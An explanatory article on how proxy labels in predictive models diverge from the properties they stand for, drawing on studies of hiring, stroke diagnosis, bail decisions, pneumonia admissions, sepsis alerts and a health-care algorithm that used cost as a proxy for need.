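# Proxy variables in predictive models: how measured targets diverge from the properties they stand for

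## What is a proxy, and why do predictive models need one?

A proxy variable is a recorded quantity that people use in place of something nobody has recorded. Sociologists use income as a proxy for social and economic position, and builders of criminal-justice models use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Predictive models estimate an unknown outcome from known facts about a case. They rely heavily on proxies because they can learn to predict an outcome only from past cases in which someone recorded it.

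*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that receives thousands of applications for every job it advertises. The company wants the applicants who would do the work well. It has no direct record of how well anyone works, but it does have the scores that managers gave its employees in performance reviews. Its engineers therefore build a model that predicts review scores from résumés, and they use it to give each applicant a predicted score.

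The company wants to know how well an applicant would do the job, which is the *property of interest*. The review score is a proxy for that property, and it is called a *proxy label* because the model learns to predict it. The facts the model receives about each person, such as a degree or years of experience, are its *features*. During *training*, a program adjusts the model until its outputs come close to employees' existing review scores. For *testing*, the engineers set some employees aside before training, run the finished model on their résumés, and compare its predictions with the scores their managers gave them.

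Performance reviews are a reasonable choice of label, since companies hold them to track how well people work. But *The Fragility of Fairness* cites extensive evidence that reviews are a poorer signal for some demographic groups than for others, and that they are too low for those groups. This is an example of *label bias*, a systematic difference between the proxy label and the property it stands for. Random error, by contrast, raises some scores and lowers others without any pattern.

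Commercial products have followed the same plan. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic screening of job applicants in April 2019. Eight built assessments from data on the client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose what the model should predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or how long people stayed.

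### Why the property goes unrecorded

Good work is missing from the company's records partly because it is abstract. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that nobody can define an objective measure of a "good" employee, let alone collect data on one. Jobs with a countable output have this problem too. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) considers a data-entry firm, which could count the data that each worker enters. Differences in home life may lead men and women to work different hours, so the size of the gap between their outputs can depend on which measure the firm chooses.

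Other properties are well defined but hard to measure. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they chose what to predict. One, who worked on an online tutoring platform, wanted to know whether new lesson texts helped weak readers. Proper test scores would have shown this, but only a small fraction of schools could supply them, and more testing would have taken time out of a crowded school calendar. The team used pupils' performance on an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability and checked it against the test scores they had.

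Some outcomes also take too long to observe. An employer might care about a person's whole career, but it cannot train a model this year on careers that are still under way, so it uses an earlier outcome instead. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in American courts on their risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

Some outcomes can never be observed because they depend on a decision that nobody made. A company doesn't know how the job applicants it rejected would have performed. A hospital that treats a patient immediately doesn't learn what would have happened without the treatment, though it may need to estimate this to decide whom to treat first. An outcome that would have followed a different decision is a *counterfactual target*. More money or time can help when an outcome is expensive or slow to measure, but neither can make a counterfactual target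 observable.

### Proxies among the inputs

In writing about algorithms, "proxy" can also mean a feature that stands in for some other fact about a person. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It notes that caseworkers under time pressure may treat a high-crime neighbourhood as a sign of drug use, and that many of the model's features may likewise stand in for underlying causes. Other features reveal facts that an employer may not lawfully consider. For example, software that analyses faces in a video interview can pick up ethnicity, sex and age even if no form asks for them.

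If a feature is a poor proxy, it does little to predict the label, so the model learns to give it little weight. Training does not test the label in this way, because it uses the label to measure the model's errors. The model's inputs still determine how much of the label's bias can reach the predictions.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured this using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20 points, as the truth. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same number of points on average, and trained models on the altered scores. The models never received the applicant's gender, but they did receive embeddings of the essays, letters, transcripts and résumés. Embeddings are long lists of numbers that a language model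 computes from a text. Given a random pair of one man and one woman, a model using these embeddings could identify the man 99.6 percent of the time. The researchers derived that a model trained on the altered scores should pass on about 91 percent of the artificial gap when only the gender cues in an application change, and the measured effect broadly followed that prediction.

Isley and colleagues also warn against blaming the label for every skewed model. An internal hiring tool at Amazon was widely reported to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and the usual explanation is that past hiring decisions were biased. They point out that a model can behave this way even with sound labels if its inputs leave out something relevant to the job that correlates with gender. Gendered words then serve as an input proxy for the missing fact. Their models, trained on the unspoiled scores,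 favoured applications with female cues by about 0.6 points, and this preference nearly disappeared in models with a broader set of features.

### Measuring, then predicting

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides model building into a measurement step and a prediction step. In the measurement step, the builders choose a recorded quantity to represent the property. In the prediction step, they fit a model that estimates this quantity from the features available at the time of a decision. Suppose *P* is how well a person would do the job, *L* is the review score and *X* is the contents of the résumé. The builders first substitute *L* for *P*. They then look for a function *f* such that *f*(*X*) is close to *L*, without using *P* in the calculation.

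The assumption that links *L* to *P* is called a measurement model. Some methods combine several proxies, and others allow for labels that are wrong more often in one group than in another. Very often, though, the measurement model is just the unstated assumption that *L* equals *P*. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help, and 66 treated the label and the property as the same thing. The builders can't learn the right measurement model from their data in the ordinary way, because that would require cases in which they had recorded both *L* and *P*.

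This is why we learn so little about the property from a good result on held-out data, the cases set aside for testing. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the test score, which is the average error over the held-out cases, is a fair estimate of the average error on new cases if the held-out cases played no part in building the model, are independent draws from the same population as the new ones, and are numerous enough. But this error is the distance between *f*(*X*) and *L*. With a million held-out employees, the company could estimate that distance very precisely and still know no more than before about the distance between *L* and *P*.

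Suppose managers rate people with a gap in their employment history one point lower than their work deserves. Résumés show these gaps, so a model trained on the ratings learns to deduct the point. The same managers rated the held-out employees, so the deduction also brings the model's predictions closer to the test scores. A model that didn't deduct the point would estimate the quality of these employees' work more accurately but do worse on the test.

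Reports of such tests often use three statistics. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the predicted label matches the recorded one. It can make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. For example, if one employee in twenty leaves within a year, a model that always predicts "stays" is 95 percent accurate. *AUC* (area under the curve) avoids this problem by measuring how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the outcome occurred than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The 99.6 percent figure for telling men's applications from women's is an AUC. *Correlation* suits quantities that vary by degree, such as review scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each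 other, with 0 meaning no such relation. All three statistics compare predictions with the recorded labels, whatever those labels measure.

The Allegheny model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, a label chosen as a proxy for severe maltreatment. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first evaluation had been too optimistic because the records of some siblings from a single report were in both the training and test data. They split the records again so that no child or report appeared in both. On the new split, a copy of the deployed model reached an AUC of 0.74, and the best candidate to replace it reached 0.80. The new split made these figures reliable measures of how well the models predicted removal, but no split of the records could test whether removal was a good proxy for severe maltreatment.

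Practitioners seem to be stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* had firm cut-offs for performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. They tolerated flaws in validity when the stakes seemed low or a better label would have cost too much. One first used a heart condition to measure complications from diabetes, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease, which was closely tied to biomarkers already among the features. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist said that clinical use would have called for more caution. The study can't establish how common such switches are, because it interviewed only fifteen people, recruited through the researchers' professional networks. But the incentive to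 make them is clear, because a switch can raise the AUC while any loss of validity doesn't show up in a comparable single score.

### Construct validity

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with tests of personality and ability. They had usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what the test was supposed to predict. That is enough when the criterion is itself what people care about. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Correlation with a criterion is not enough when no available criterion fully captures the quality in question. For such cases, the paper sets out the idea of *construct validity*. A construct is an attribute that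 researchers postulate in people and assume is reflected in test performance, and construct validity concerns whether a test measures that attribute.

Their discussion of a psychiatrist's ratings could also apply to managers' ratings. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a drawing test reveals "compulsive rigidity", and use the psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. Asked about one patient, the psychiatrist admits that the man seemed easy-going, but says he rated him as rigid because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test may be as good a sample of rigid behaviour as the blotter incident, and using the ratings as the criterion does not make them the better measure.

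Cronbach and Meehl wanted a pattern of evidence rather than a single correlation to show what a test measures. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, that correlation needs no further justification. But it is weak evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might be measuring academic ambition instead. The evidence is stronger if scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Such a pattern can even justify overruling the original criterion. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but later came to trust thermometers more than touch. Similarly, when a model disagrees with its labels, the labels may be wrong, but showing this takes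 evidence from outside the labels.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to computational systems. They argue that many of the harms discussed in work on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it, and that computer scientists overlook this mismatch because they concentrate on predicting held-out data. Even the simplest way to measure socioeconomic status, using income alone, assumes that status depends only on income and that the income figure is free of error. It would underestimate the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. They write that construct validity is "always a matter of degree", so nobody can establish it once and for all. Most of the many methods for assessing it compare the proxy with other information about the same people.

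Theorists disagree about whether validity is a feature of the measure itself, for instance a causal link from the attribute to the score, or of the conclusion that somebody draws from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish these views and adopt the second, which fits predictive models well. Review scores might support a sound conclusion about which applicants a firm's managers will rate highly, but a poor one about which applicants would do the best work.

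### The oracle test

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a thought experiment for distinguishing prediction problems from other problems. They imagine an oracle that reveals, with perfect accuracy, whether each person will have the outcome the model predicts, and ask which of the earlier worries about the model would remain.

In Allegheny County, several concerns would remain even with an oracle that predicted removals from home perfectly. Its predictions would not show why a child was going to be removed or whether helping the family could prevent it. They would also leave out other considerations that bear on which services a family should get. The choice of label would remain a problem too. If people report, screen and investigate families of different races at different rates, removal may track maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others, and the oracle's predictions would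 reproduce that unevenness exactly. Guerdan and colleagues observe that the concerns that remain under perfect prediction often belong to the measurement step.

For the hiring company, the oracle would correctly predict each applicant's future review score. Applicants with a gap in their employment history would still lose their point, even though every prediction was correct. The company could stop working on the model, but it would still have to find out how its managers arrive at their scores.

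## How does a recorded outcome come to differ from the property it stands for?

A manager giving a review score sees part of an employee's work, forgets some of it and judges the rest, and each step can make the score less accurate. Medical records show this kind of process more clearly, because later events sometimes reveal what was wrong with a patient all along.

*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) uses stroke prediction as its example, which Beer retells in *On the Hazards of Proxies II*. The task is to identify emergency patients at high risk of a stroke, since the symptoms can be subtle. The data cover about 200,000 visits to one hospital's emergency department. The label is a diagnosis of stroke in the week of the visit, and the features are demographics and every diagnosis in the patient's record from the year before. The model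 is a logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, and it does well on the usual statistics. Its largest weights go to a previous stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as a doctor would expect, but also to accidental injury, colonoscopy and sinusitis.

Colonoscopies don't cause strokes. They might mark older patients, but the model received demographic facts separately. The better explanation is that the label is a billing code or a doctor's note. Before one can enter the record, a person must have a stroke, seek care, and get a test that leads to the diagnosis. If we ignore false diagnoses, the probabilities multiply:

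P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(visit, given a stroke) × P(test and diagnosis, given a stroke and a visit)

People who go to the doctor readily are more likely to complete the last two steps, and also more likely to have a colonoscopy or sinusitis on file. So the model learns partly who has strokes and partly who uses health care, and it would underrate the risk of a patient who rarely sees a doctor. Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data contain errors in the features as well as in the label. Here, readiness to seek care affects both, so a model can easily learn it. They built the model to make this point, and nobody meant to deploy it.

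Many cases can be lost at the second step. HCPLive's *Educate Your Patients on the Common Signs* describes interviews with Black and white Americans aged 45 and over, of whom 2,124 reported at least one stroke symptom but no confirmed diagnosis. Of these, 51.4 percent had not sought care. Many of the symptoms probably had other causes, so this is not a count of missed strokes. But any stroke for which a person never sought care would be missing from hospital records.

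### Random and systematic error

Random error is the simplest reason for a label to be wrong. Its causes are unrelated to the person being labeled, such as a clerk hitting the wrong key. Random errors in a quantity such as a review score tend to cancel out when a model averages over many people, but those in a yes-or-no label don't.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use a standard formula for this. Let *p* be the true share of people with a condition. Let *a* be the chance that the record shows the condition in someone who doesn't have it (the false positive rate), and *b* the chance that the record misses it in someone who does (the false negative rate). The recorded share *r* is then

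*r* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Suppose 2 percent of patients have a stroke, and clerks swap "stroke" and "no stroke" in 1 percent of records, regardless of the patient. The records will show strokes in 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 98 = 2.96 percent of patients, and about a third of those strokes will be entry errors. A model trained on these records will predict risks that are too high on average. But the patients with the highest recorded risk will still be those with the highest true risk, as long as the chance of recording a stroke as no stroke and the chance of the reverse error are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1.

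That protection disappears when the error rates differ between groups. Suppose the true rate of stroke is 2 percent in each of two groups, but hospitals record 90 percent of the strokes in the first and 50 percent in the second, with no false positives. The recorded rates will be 1.8 percent and 1.0 percent, and a model that fits them perfectly will predict that members of the first group are nearly twice as likely to have a stroke. Even if the true rate in the second group were 3 percent, its recorded rate would be 1.5 percent, still lower than the first group's. The records would look the same if the second group really did have fewer strokes, so a hospital cannot find the error by studying the records more closely.

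Strokes are unusual because researchers can often tell later that a patient had one, even if the first doctor missed it. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, used this to study emergency departments in Florida. Doctors there were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. This gap is smaller than the fivefold one in the invented example, but of the same kind. *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data* also lists Hispanic people, women, older people on Medicare and people in rural areas among those less likely to get a diagnosis in time for treatment.

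Recording habits also vary between institutions. Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, compared records from several health-care providers while studying how well a diabetes model from a large hospital would work at a small one. Providers recorded obesity at very different rates for patients with a similar body mass index. Some doctors were also more inclined than others to ask patients to fast, which is necessary for diagnosing impaired fasting glucose. A model trained at one hospital reflects that hospital's recording habits, so a diagnosis that predicted diabetes well there may predict little at another.

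### Outcomes recorded only for some people

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues group all these errors as outcome measurement error, one of five sources of target variable bias, their term for label bias. The other four are selective labels, selection bias, intervention effects and confounding. These four arise only when the decision a model is meant to inform also affects the outcome. For example, a court's decision to hold a defendant in jail determines whether that person can miss a hearing. A meal's nutritional content doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of it, so a model that estimates it is subject only to measurement error.

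*Selective labels* are outcomes that people can record only after a certain decision. A court learns whether a defendant skips a hearing only if it releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Suppose 100 defendants have identical court files. Judges detain 40 and release 60, and 6 of those released, or 10 percent, fail to appear. If none of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, the rate for all 100 is 6 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 46 percent. Without some assumption about how the judges chose, the data can't narrow the range further.

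Missing outcomes affect tests of a model as well as its training. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy on the observed cases may be overstated where it matters most. If a model and the judges agree on detaining people who would have caused no trouble, nobody sees the mistake. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of decisions that are wrong, and fairness by how close two groups are in the share receiving a given decision. By these measures, they can still sometimes construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

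The harm from selective labels depends on how the earlier decisions were made. If judges had released people by lottery, the 60 would be a fair sample of the 100 and the 10 percent would be a sound estimate. *Selection bias* arises when facts about the person influenced the decision. Suppose judges release nine in ten defendants who have a fixed address and one in ten who don't. The data will then include few people without an address, so a model will have few cases to learn from for that group. According to Guerdan and colleagues, models that predict re-arrest perform worse for groups that courts have tended to deny bail.

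Statisticians can correct for this if the judges relied only on facts in the file. Released defendants then still resemble detained ones with the same type of file, so an analyst can count each released defendant without an address ten times and each one with an address 1.1 times. Liu and colleagues use this kind of weighting in one of their estimators. The weighting fails if judges never release a certain type of defendant, because there are then no released defendants of that type to count.

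Weighting also fails if the judges knew something that isn't in the file and that influenced both their decision and the outcome, a problem called *confounding*. Suppose the judges released the 60 defendants because relatives in the courtroom promised to drive them to the next hearing, and this promise is also part of the reason only 6 failed to appear. If 30 percent of the 40 detained defendants would have failed to appear, that adds 12 failures, and the true rate for all 100 is 18 percent. The model learns 10 percent, and weighting can't correct this because the files are identical. In medicine, Bastani gives a doctor's advice and a patient's own efforts to stay healthy as examples of important facts missing from records.

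Guerdan and colleagues point out that when a person has information that the model lacks, it causes less trouble if the decision doesn't affect the outcome. The person may then improve on the model's estimate without changing the labels.

### Telling a doctor's knowledge from a doctor's mistake

When a model rates a patient as high-risk and the doctor orders no test, confounding makes the doctor's decision hard to interpret. The doctor may have seen something reassuring that isn't in the model's data, or may have made a mistake. Researchers can't tell which, because there is no test result to check.

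Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, faced this problem with tests for heart attack in emergency departments. They trained a model on the patients who had been tested and then looked at what later happened to the others. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk who gained nothing from it. They also left patients at predictably high risk untested, some of whom later came to serious harm. The researchers confirmed the result by comparing shifts with different testing rates. This comparison is less affected by what individual doctors saw in individual patients, because the shift on which patients arrive should have little to do with how ill they are. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

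A model that copied the doctors' testing decisions would therefore have reproduced both kinds of error. Predicting test results avoids that, but someone still has to decide which result counts as a heart attack. Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, asks whether the variable should be troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or ST-elevation, a pattern on an electrocardiogram.

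### When treatment changes the outcome

Even when a hospital records an outcome for every patient, that outcome can differ from the property it stands for, because the hospital's own treatment helped to produce it. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a well-known case from 1995. A team that included Rich Caruana was building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. The label was whether the patient died, and a neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86.

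Another program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors told the computer scientists the likely reason. They knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. The neural network also rated patients with asthma as low-risk. If the hospital had used it to decide whom to admit, it could have denied them the care that kept their death rate low.

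Guerdan and colleagues call this an *intervention effect*. What a model should predict depends on the decision. A school choosing pupils for tutoring needs to know how likely each one is to fail without it, while a bank needs to know how likely an applicant is to default if it grants the loan. In either case, a model trained on recorded outcomes mixes outcomes under different decisions. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work by Coston and others showing that, when the decision is whom to help, such a model underestimates the risk of high-risk people who would respond best to help. Because these people did well when they were helped in the past, they look as if they didn't need it.

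Treatment can change both the outcome and the errors in its record. In their paper on counterfactual prediction, Guerdan and colleagues imagine a patient whom a hospital might enrol in a closer-care programme. Without the programme, the patient has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. With it, the patient has no heart attack, but a doctor wrongly diagnoses one. Both records would be wrong, and relying on them would favour leaving the patient out of the programme.

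They also re-analysed data from a real programme of this sort, in which the cost of care stood for medical need. The false positive rate was 0.37 among patients outside the programme and 0.64 among those enrolled, and the false negative rates were 0.39 and 0.13. Closer supervision would have this effect because it generates costs beyond what a patient's health alone would explain. The programme did not choose its patients at random, though, so supervision may not have caused the whole difference. Correcting every label with the full population's rates, 0.37 and 0.38, would be about right for patients outside the programme but badly wrong for those in it.

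### Target specification bias

Tal uses the pneumonia case to argue that a label can be free of error and still measure the wrong thing. There is no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths, but whether a patient died depended partly on the care that patients like that usually got. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care, because that would tell them who most needed a bed. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. It arises when the recorded variable does not match the target as the decision makers define it, usually because they have a counterfactual target in mind.

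Diagnoses raise the same difficulty. Suppose a skin cancer model learns from biopsy results. The biopsies may be highly reliable, but Black patients in the United States typically receive their diagnosis at a later stage, so the data may include few early cancers in Black patients. On Tal's account, a doctor wants to predict the diagnosis a patient would have received if diagnosis worked equally well for everyone.

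Tal separates this from more familiar problems. A clerk who enters a positive test as negative makes an error of data acquisition. A test that misses a disease produces what Tal calls label bias, a narrower use of the term than in the previous section. *Proxy bias* arises when the label and the target are different kinds of property, as when the cost of care stands for the severity of an illness. A hospital can reduce proxy bias by finding a better label, such as severity itself. It can't do this in the pneumonia case, where the label and the target are both death from pneumonia and differ only in the circumstances. Every recorded death happened under the care that doctors actually chose. Tal accepts that the word "proxy" could be stretched to cover this too, but thinks that would hide the difference in remedies.

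More data from the same hospital would not help either, because its doctors would keep sending asthmatics to intensive care. A standard fairness rule that equalises some measure of performance across groups of patients would also fail, because that measure would still depend on recorded deaths. In principle, the hospital could remove the distortion by giving asthmatics ordinary care and counting how many died, but no one could justify doing that.

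Tal argues that a model can match reliable records and work on new cases but still be inaccurate, because even perfect records of what happened are only evidence about what would have happened under equal care. One objection is that nobody designed machine learning to predict counterfactuals, but Tal responds that this confuses the ideal label with the target. The response is convincing for decisions about treatment, though for other purposes the recorded outcome may be exactly what people want to predict. A hospital that needs to forecast next winter's deaths under its current practices should count asthmatics as low-risk, because under those practices they are.

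The level of care also has to be specified before anyone can estimate risk under equal care. Asthmatics might be in great danger if every patient stayed at home and in little danger if every patient went to intensive care. To decide whether to admit a patient, a doctor needs to compare that patient's risk at home and in hospital. Tal allows for several such counterfactual predictions and leaves the choice to clinical judgement, noting that some comparisons would be useless. For instance, it makes little sense to treat children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults.

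Tal suggests borrowing a method from the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has, so physicists treat even their best atomic clocks as slightly wrong. They vary the density of the atoms in a clock, use theory and statistics to predict its frequency at zero density, and count the uncertainty of that prediction as part of the clock's own. Tal wants the builders of medical models to likewise state what should be equal in the imagined scenario, test hypotheses about how real care departs from it, and report accuracy against that target with a margin of uncertainty. By this standard, raising the predicted risk of asthmatics would make the model more accurate, even though it would fit the recorded deaths less well.

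Hospitals can't vary treatments as freely as physicists can vary the density of caesium. The method in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* requires that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If a hospital sends all its asthmatics to intensive care, no calculation from its records can recover how they would have fared under ordinary care. That evidence would have to come from other hospitals or from general medical knowledge, which the doctors used to explain the rule about asthma.

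### Predicting what clinicians already suspect

Doctors' decisions can also enter a model through its features. Yuan (2020) describes "knowledge parasitism", in which a model piggybacks on clinicians' decisions and expertise. A test order often means that a doctor suspects a disease, so a model that has the order as an input can predict the diagnosis well. The prediction is then less likely to add to what the doctor already thinks.

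Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its inputs include signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

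In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined how much of this performance came before doctors suspected sepsis. They studied 77,582 stays at the same medical centre. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. But doctors often act before that point, for example by ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics. When the researchers excluded predictions made after such signs of suspicion, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Both studies tested the original version of the model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training can adapt a model to a hospital's patients, but the model can still learn from signs of suspicion if they remain among its inputs.

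## What happened when health-care cost stood for health need?

Many American health systems run care management programmes to help people with complex illnesses before they have an emergency. Patients get attention from dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial predictive software to rank their patients and offer places to those near the top.

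Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these products. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial algorithm, but this team had its inputs, its scores, the label it predicted, and records of what later happened to the patients.

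The health systems wanted to know who had the greatest need for care, but the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Its features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

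### Equal scores and unequal health

The researchers studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race or ethnicity. The average age was about 51. All the patients had insurance, 71 percent through a commercial plan and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people.

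The team tested the scores against a measure of need that did not come from spending. They used electronic health records to count each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year for which the algorithm had predicted costs. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active conditions, 26.3 percent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

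Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps implied differences in death rates of 7.6 and 30 percent, respectively. Several checks ruled out a large distortion from the programme improving the health of the people it enrolled.

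The team then simulated what would happen if the gap in health disappeared. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The rise to 46.5 percent comes from a simulation that did not retrain the algorithm. The simulation used the health that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, and it only replaced white patients with Black patients. The figure therefore measures the size of the disparity at the cut-off, and a real replacement for the algorithm would change the selection by less. Later writers sometimes misreport this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes the rise to changing the label from cost to illness.

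### Why accurate predictions of cost were biased

A score is *calibrated* for an outcome across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. The algorithm came close to this for cost, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

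Let *R* be the score, *C* the cost and *H* the number of chronic conditions, and write E[*C* | *R*] for the average cost of people with a given score. The algorithm roughly satisfied the first of these equations but not the second:

E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, white]

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white]

Both can hold only if the relationship between cost and health at each score is the same for the two groups, and here it differed. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, and among those with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144.

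An example with invented figures shows how this produces the bias. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a patient's costs, and a Black patient costs $2,000 less than a white patient with the same conditions. A white patient with four conditions then costs $8,000, and so does a Black patient with five. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

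Leaving race out of the features did not prevent this. The algorithm used each patient's past costs, which already reflected how much care the person had received.

Black patients in the sample had 58 percent more active conditions than white patients on average (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). Their higher average spending also made the problem harder to see, because a quick look at the data might have suggested that a cost label would favour them.

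Since everyone in the sample had insurance, lack of coverage can't explain the spending gap. Poverty can still keep insured people from seeing a doctor if they have no transport, can't leave work or have nobody to look after their children. Race can also affect care through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of their patients, or patients' distrust of doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a white doctor. The researchers did not try to estimate how much of the gap each cause explained, and the bias in the scores would be the same whatever each cause's share.

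*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias. The cost algorithm is a good example because its calibration for cost was nearly equal across groups.

### Training on a different label

If the label caused the bias, changing only the label should change who gets selected. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three models in the same way, without using race, on a random two-thirds of their data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

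The team then selected the patients in the held-out third of the data whom each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile. The table gives these patients' share of all costs and conditions in that third, and the percentage of them who were Black.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
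| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers emphasise that the models performed similarly. Each did reasonably well even on the outcomes it was not trained to predict, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. The models trained on total cost and on chronic conditions found almost the same share of avoidable costs. A hospital comparing them on that measure would have had little reason to prefer either, although it would have enrolled quite different people depending on which it bought.

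The model trained on conditions found about 40 percent more of the conditions than the model trained on total cost, but missed about a quarter of the total costs that the cost model found. A health system that mainly wanted to forecast its spending would have good reason to keep the cost label.

The fair comparison for the 26.7 percent is the 14.1 percent from the retrained cost model, because both models were trained on the same hospital's patients. The commercial product, whose top group was 17.7 percent Black, was trained on national data.

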